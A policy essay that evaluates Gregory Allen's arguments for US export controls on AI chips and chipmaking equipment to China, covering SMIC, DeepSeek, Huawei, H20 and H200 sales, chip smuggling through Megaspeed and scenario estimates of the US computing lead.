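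The earlier controls on SMIC had also been badly written. From December 2020, BIS's default was to refuse licenses for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below. But almost all of that equipment can also make 14nm chips, so very little was uniquely required. Suppliers pointed this out in their applications, and Commerce often approved them. The Japanese and Dutch controls didn't take effect until July and September 2023. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from those two countries.

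Allen argued, correctly, that a policy can miss some of its goals and still be useful. But he had said in 2022 that these equipment controls would be especially hard to evade, and in the 2023 commentary, published before the phone came out, he wrote that China "could spend a trillion dollars and still fail". SMIC made the phone's processor with American equipment, so the phone doesn't refute the second claim, but it does show that China could get further with foreign machines it already owned than he had suggested.

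### DeepSeek and a smaller goal

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that Allen judged broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. Many commentators thought this proved that the controls had failed, and Allen partly agreed. DeepSeek had reported training V3, a model it released a month before R1, on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally because the threshold was badly drawn.

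But he rejected the idea that the controls had made DeepSeek efficient. American companies were also cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance, because it saved them money. DeepSeek had published its methods, so an American company with more chips could use them and get better results. He also pointed out that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it sold to China meant one fewer for another customer, probably an American one.

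DeepSeek also gave him a new reason to focus on hardware. He thought there was strong evidence that it had trained its models partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. If a competitor can copy a model cheaply, keeping it secret gives little protection. But the owner of a large data center still has an advantage, because it can serve more users and run the model longer on each problem.

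This makes China's own chip production the main threat. Government officials told Allen that Huawei had used shell companies to get around the export controls and obtain more than 2 million AI chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so this was enough for a million chips, or about 750,000 after the quarter that fail during assembly. Each has about 60 percent of the performance of an H100 for running finished models, so the whole stock would match about 450,000 H100s, more than twice as many as in the largest cluster then operating. This figure overstates the stock's usefulness, because Huawei's software was poor and engineers had trouble making many of the chips work together.

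SMIC was doing less well. A wafer holds about 80 of Huawei's dies, and sources told Allen that only about 16 of them worked fully. But SMIC had bought unused American equipment from other Chinese companies and expected to process 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used all those wafers for AI chips, which Allen thought unlikely, it could make enough dies for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, before losses in assembly.

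These figures come from anonymous officials and industry sources, and the *Financial Times* had reported that SMIC's yield was twice as high. They are still some evidence, because they make the policy Allen supports look worse. He blamed slow and careless enforcement. News of a plan to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, leaked in August 2024, four months before the rule took effect, and Huawei stockpiled at least a year's supply. Allen compared this to a government that debates whether to launch a surprise attack and compromises by attacking without surprise.

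Allen now had much more modest aims for the controls, which he thought could "at best slow and disrupt" smuggling and Chinese chip production. His clearest estimate to date is that even very aggressive controls are unlikely to give the United States a lead of more than a year or two.

### The million-chip cluster

Allen made his strongest claim for the export controls in Senate testimony in December 2025. He said that if the Biden administration had not blocked exports of advanced AI chips, it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that the first cluster of a million AI chips would be in China.

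He cited two Chinese executives as evidence that the ban was working. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and money never had been. Both had reason to know, and although they might also have wanted to encourage Washington to relax the rules, Liang was talking to a Chinese outlet, and Chinese state media were saying the opposite.

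Allen also cited Liang's statement that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributed this to the H800. In the interview, Liang was describing less efficient training methods and use of data, so the figure isn't evidence about the controls. Allen's explanation is also hard to reconcile with his 2025 report, where he wrote that the H800 was so close to the original that there was almost no demand for smuggled chips.

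The executives' statements show that Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get, but not that China would have built the largest cluster. Allen based that claim on a comparison in his 2025 report, where he wrote that leading Chinese companies had been spending nearly as much on data centers as American ones before the controls. But American spending has since grown enormously, and Allen told the senators that five American companies would probably spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026. China would very likely have had far more computing power without the controls, but "perhaps even likely" seems too strong a description of its chances of building the first million-chip cluster.

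Allen considered the controls on manufacturing equipment the most important. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, in April 2018, but the controls kept it from getting one. At the end of 2025, its most advanced process was still 7nm. Allen also argued that the 2020 controls on Huawei had protected Nvidia, because Huawei had launched a 7nm AI chip in 2019 and Nvidia didn't sell one until 2020.

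### Nvidia's sales to China

In August 2025, as the US government was becoming more willing to allow chip sales to China, Allen argued against letting China buy the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for running AI models. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), he said that if the two countries were in a race, Americans should ask when they wanted to help the other side, and that the best Chinese AI companies all said that "buying H20s would help".

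On January 13, 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and began judging applications case by case, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*. Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by February 24, a Commerce official told Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Allen's objection to the H20 applies more strongly to the H200. He returned to the military argument in an NPR interview on December 2, 2026, explaining why advanced American chips in China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*).

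### Catastrophic risk, general AI and talks with China

The third goal of the 2017 study, managing catastrophic risk, gets little attention in these writings. The 2023 CSIS commentary mentions a statement from May of that year in which AI scientists and executives compared the risks of advanced AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Allen responded that none of those risks would be easier to manage if China became an "AI-enabled authoritarian superpower". He may be right, but he used the danger as one more reason to stay ahead of China and didn't say what the leading country should do about it.

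In the 2023 testimony, Allen said that talks with China's military about military accidents were "worth pursuing" and could make a war less likely. He disclosed that the second of the two Chinese refusals came at defense talks in 2021, where he had given the Pentagon's presentation on reducing the risk of AI causing unintended attacks or escalation. That refusal came before the October 2022 controls, so they can't explain it, although the US had already blacklisted Huawei and SMIC. Allen saw no conflict between seeking such talks and denying China chips, and he recommended both to the commission.

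By 2025 he was also writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. In the CSIS report on DeepSeek, he wrote that the controls had given the United States time "to win the race to AGI" and then to build more durable advantages. He didn't discuss whether the winner could control such a system, or whether racing would leave less time to make it safe. A report on chips and competition needn't cover everything, but if the controls are meant to gain time, it matters a great deal whether any of that time goes to safety.

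## Where critics disagree, and what the evidence shows

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the best-known critic of the chip controls. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US policy, he argues that tighter rules would only speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American ones. Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake, but some researchers at CSIS, where Allen worked, have made similar arguments.

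### Do controls speed up China's own industry?

Peter Wennink, who then ran the Dutch lithography company ASML, warned in 2021 that export controls would force China to work in earnest on replacing foreign technology with its own. He expected China to be able to do everything itself within 15 years, and Western equipment makers to lose the Chinese market. Tudor Brown, a former director of SMIC, thought the controls would slow China for two to five years. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* quotes both men. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American chipmaking tools, because buyers no longer trust American suppliers.

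Allen answered these arguments in late 2024, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He pointed out that China had the goal of making its own chip equipment long before the controls. A government roadmap from September 2015 set targets for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90nm to 32nm chips by 2020 and to make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines by 2030. He also collected research spending figures for the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers. Their spending had grown very rapidly since 2015, but the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. If the October 2022 controls had set off a boom, the rate should have risen.

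Allen admitted that the slowdown has other possible explanations. Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling foreign tools, which may have temporarily reduced demand for local ones. His data also leave out Huawei, which doesn't publish figures for its equipment subsidiaries. This omission is serious because Huawei had more reason than almost any other company to respond to the controls by building its own tools.

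Chinese chipmaking equipment was still well behind. Chinese companies supplied 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023 by Allen's count, or about 15 percent by the research firm Bernstein's estimate, and nearly all of it was for older chips. In a survey by the bank UBS, 97 percent of respondents expected Chinese toolmakers to break through in non-critical equipment, but only 3 percent expected a breakthrough in critical equipment within three years. DIIS's *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, which reports the survey, also notes in the critics' favor that China's satellite industry grew up after the United States restricted sales of satellite technology, although DIIS thinks satellites had features that made this easier.

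Allen's own examples are solar cells and electric cars. The United States never controlled exports of the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates production of both. The Chinese company Naura makes equipment for solar cells and for chips, and Allen says China has been less successful in chip equipment because it is much harder to make. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and helped its local suppliers improve, and those suppliers now also sell to Tesla's competitors.

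Both cases show that doing business with China doesn't keep it dependent. They provide little evidence on whether controls speed up indigenization, since neither industry faced controls. Allen warned against drawing confident conclusions from such anecdotes.

The case of YMTC, a Chinese memory chipmaker, supports the critics on one point, that the controls made China more eager to replace American tools. In 2019 YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, a project that occupied more than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, and Allen says it acted out of fear of future ones. Washington had cut off ZTE only the year before, so American export policy very likely caused the project. Allen counts the project as part of the "strong evidence" that the controls had this effect.

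Allen denies that this proves the controls sped up indigenization, because progress depends on much more than eagerness. His better argument for keeping the controls now is that Chinese companies will prepare for the next cutoff whatever Washington does, so half measures bring "nearly all of the costs" of a strict policy and few of the benefits. That is a good reason not to loosen the controls, but it doesn't show that imposing them was wise.

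### Lost sales

Critics also argue that the controls hurt chip companies financially. These companies spend heavily before they sell anything, so they need large sales to spread the cost. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* argues that the controls make this harder, and cites a New York Fed report which found that affected American companies were not replacing lost Chinese customers with new ones in allied countries. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) raises the same concern about companies in allied countries.

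Allen found that the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their sales faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. He thinks stockpiling is the most likely reason, in which case some of those sales would otherwise have come in later years.

Allen also relies on Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, who told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts worldwide demand for wafers and doesn't care which country makes them. Allen concludes that the controls moved demand for advanced tools to other countries rather than destroying it. This is convincing for ASML, since every factory that makes the most advanced chips has to buy its machines. But an American company with Japanese competitors can still lose a Chinese customer to one of them.

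The greatest harm Allen found was to American manufacturing. In 2016, American companies' equipment sales to China were about 1.1 times equipment exports from the United States to China. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the companies increasingly supplied China from places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way around rules that covered only goods shipped from the United States.

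Export controls haven't stopped Nvidia from growing very fast, and it isn't short of money for research. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Its licensed sales of data center chips to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the total. Chinese demand contributed more than that, since some of the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere ended up in China.

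### The nuclear submarines

In his 2024 report and his 2025 testimony, Allen imagined the United States letting China buy as many American nuclear submarines as it wanted. By the critics' logic, the sales would pay for American research and discourage China from building its own submarines, so the American lead would grow. Allen thinks China would instead copy the technology as fast as possible and keep funding its own industry.

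The analogy works fairly well for chipmaking equipment, the subject of the 2024 report. When Allen reused the passage for the Senate, he added AI chips to it. The analogy is weaker for chips because they are much harder to copy without the right factory. Nvidia also hopes that Chinese developers will write software for its chips and then find it expensive to switch, and submarines have no equivalent. The main reason not to sell China submarines is that it could use them in a war. Both sides of the chip debate accept that some chips are dangerous in that way, but they disagree about which ones and how dangerous they are.

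### Selling China slower chips

The Trump administration acted on the idea that selling chips to China would make it dependent on American technology. In April 2025 the administration had required a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the October 2023 export rules. The requirement stopped sales, but in July the administration reversed course. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best chips. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

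The next step was the H200, which has more than six times the H20's score under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formula. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to approved customers. BIS set the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The seller must also certify that the exports won't delay American orders. On paper, that certification meets Allen's objection that every chip sold to China is one fewer for somebody else.

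Beijing then restricted imports of the H200. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet companies each got about 10,000 H200s. But around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 does at least as much computing as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had more computing power than Allen had estimated for Huawei's entire stock of chips from TSMC. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but didn't explain why.

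This is the best evidence so far for Allen's claim that no change in American policy will persuade China to give up self-reliance. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and their government limited how many they could have. Huang could reply that Beijing learned to distrust American suppliers because of the controls, and the YMTC case suggests he would be partly right. But that would mean the time to make China dependent was before 2018. In 2026, the main effect of selling slower chips is to give Chinese companies more computing power, up to the limit Beijing allows.

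### Smuggled and rented chips

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and said no company could stop smuggling alone.

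Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that US officials are investigating. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, about three weeks after BIS blocked sales to Chinese-owned companies worldwide and four days after a new Singapore company took ownership of it. Megaspeed had no customers or experience and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire gives these details in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on the *New York Times*.

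Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. BIS didn't add it to the Entity List until November 2026. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire called his answers evasive.

The largest estimate of the leak comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips.

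Their public evidence is trade data. China reports importing 75 times more Taiwanese servers by value than Taiwan reports sending there. The ratio alone proves little, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it went first, and many of the servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell. The prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues use such statistics to estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data and keeps most of it private, so outsiders can't check the 1.5-gigawatt figure, but large-scale smuggling now seems hard to deny.

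Chinese companies were also renting restricted chips in foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, tries to stop both practices:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if they know it will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
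- Exporters need a license to send the chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a company with its headquarters in the United States.
- Foreign chip factories must check more carefully who is behind the designs they manufacture.

The rule had effects within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for some data centers on hold. But Chinese companies can still legally buy chips in the United States, build data centers there, and use them from China. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips.

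Allen's 2022 list of gaps holds up well. Megaspeed's history involves three of them: foreign data centers, shell companies and weak enforcement. But he underestimated how heavily the government would rely on Nvidia to check its own customers. The list also supports his critics, because the government took four years to close a gap that Allen had described within days of the first rules. Allen would answer that this delay is a reason to enforce the controls properly, but it is also a reason to judge them by how well Washington has enforced them so far.

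### How large the American lead is

Rhodium Group estimated, under two policies, how much more computing power the United States would have in 2027 than Chinese companies could use, including what they rent abroad. Under the first policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud companies. Under the second, it enforces the controls strictly, stops smuggling and remote access, and cancels the H200 licenses. The American advantage would be 7 times under the first policy and 12 times under the second. If the American total were the same in both cases, strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with about 40 percent less computing power.

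The results for 2030 depend on how many AI chips China can make for itself. Rhodium Group ran one case in which Chinese production grows slowly and another in which it grows quickly.

| US advantage in computing power, 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

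These are scenarios, not measurements, but they help show how much depends on the argument about indigenization. For any given level of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. If the critics are entirely right that strict controls cause the fast growth and looser ones would have kept it slow, the American advantage is fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would be the worse choice by 2030 only if it sped up Chinese production even more than the fast-growth scenario assumes. Rhodium Group expects Washington to choose a policy between the two, which would be a poor choice if Allen is right about half measures.

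The gap between Chinese and American models is smaller than the gap in computing power. In December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were some months behind the best publicly released American ones. American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the real gap was probably larger. A lag of months is consistent with Allen's estimate that even aggressive controls would give a lead of no more than a year or two. It also shows that a large advantage in chips doesn't produce an equally large one in models, partly because Chinese companies can use distillation. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, relayed a CNBC report that tighter access to chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

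### The danger of racing

Some scholars think treating AI as a race is itself the problem. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can help start one and makes governments less willing to discuss shared risks. Once a race begins, developers are tempted to cut corners on safety.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had worked out part of this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus care finishes first, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster. The danger rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each team minds another's victory. It falls when capability matters more than cutting corners, since a team that is far ahead can be careful and still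 win. Chip controls would probably reduce the danger by giving the United States a bigger lead and increase it by making the two countries more hostile, but we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

In his 2025 testimony, Allen called the space race a "helpful analogy" for the strategic importance of AI, but he also pointed out a difference. The Apollo program cost about $326 billion in today's money over 13 years, while five American companies were expected to spend more than that on AI in 2026 alone, without the government directing them to. These companies are also competing with each other, so they would still have strong reasons to hurry if Washington stopped talking about a race with China.

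Some supporters of the export controls now argue that they would make it possible to slow AI development. Rhodium Group attributes this view to the AI company Anthropic, among others. These supporters think AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and they consider this dangerous enough to justify limiting how fast the most advanced AI is developed. They think the United States can accept such limits only if something also slows China down. This is a reason for wanting a lead that Allen doesn't give in his writing on the race to AGI. But the export rules don't require any American company to slow down, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

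It is also hard to show that the controls have prevented cooperation. China's military was already refusing to discuss AI risks before October 2022. The November 2026 rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and the two presidents still discussed AI there. The controls may still make Beijing less willing to agree to limits on its own AI. They also give Washington something to offer, as it did with the H200, although Beijing then left most of those chips in Hong Kong.
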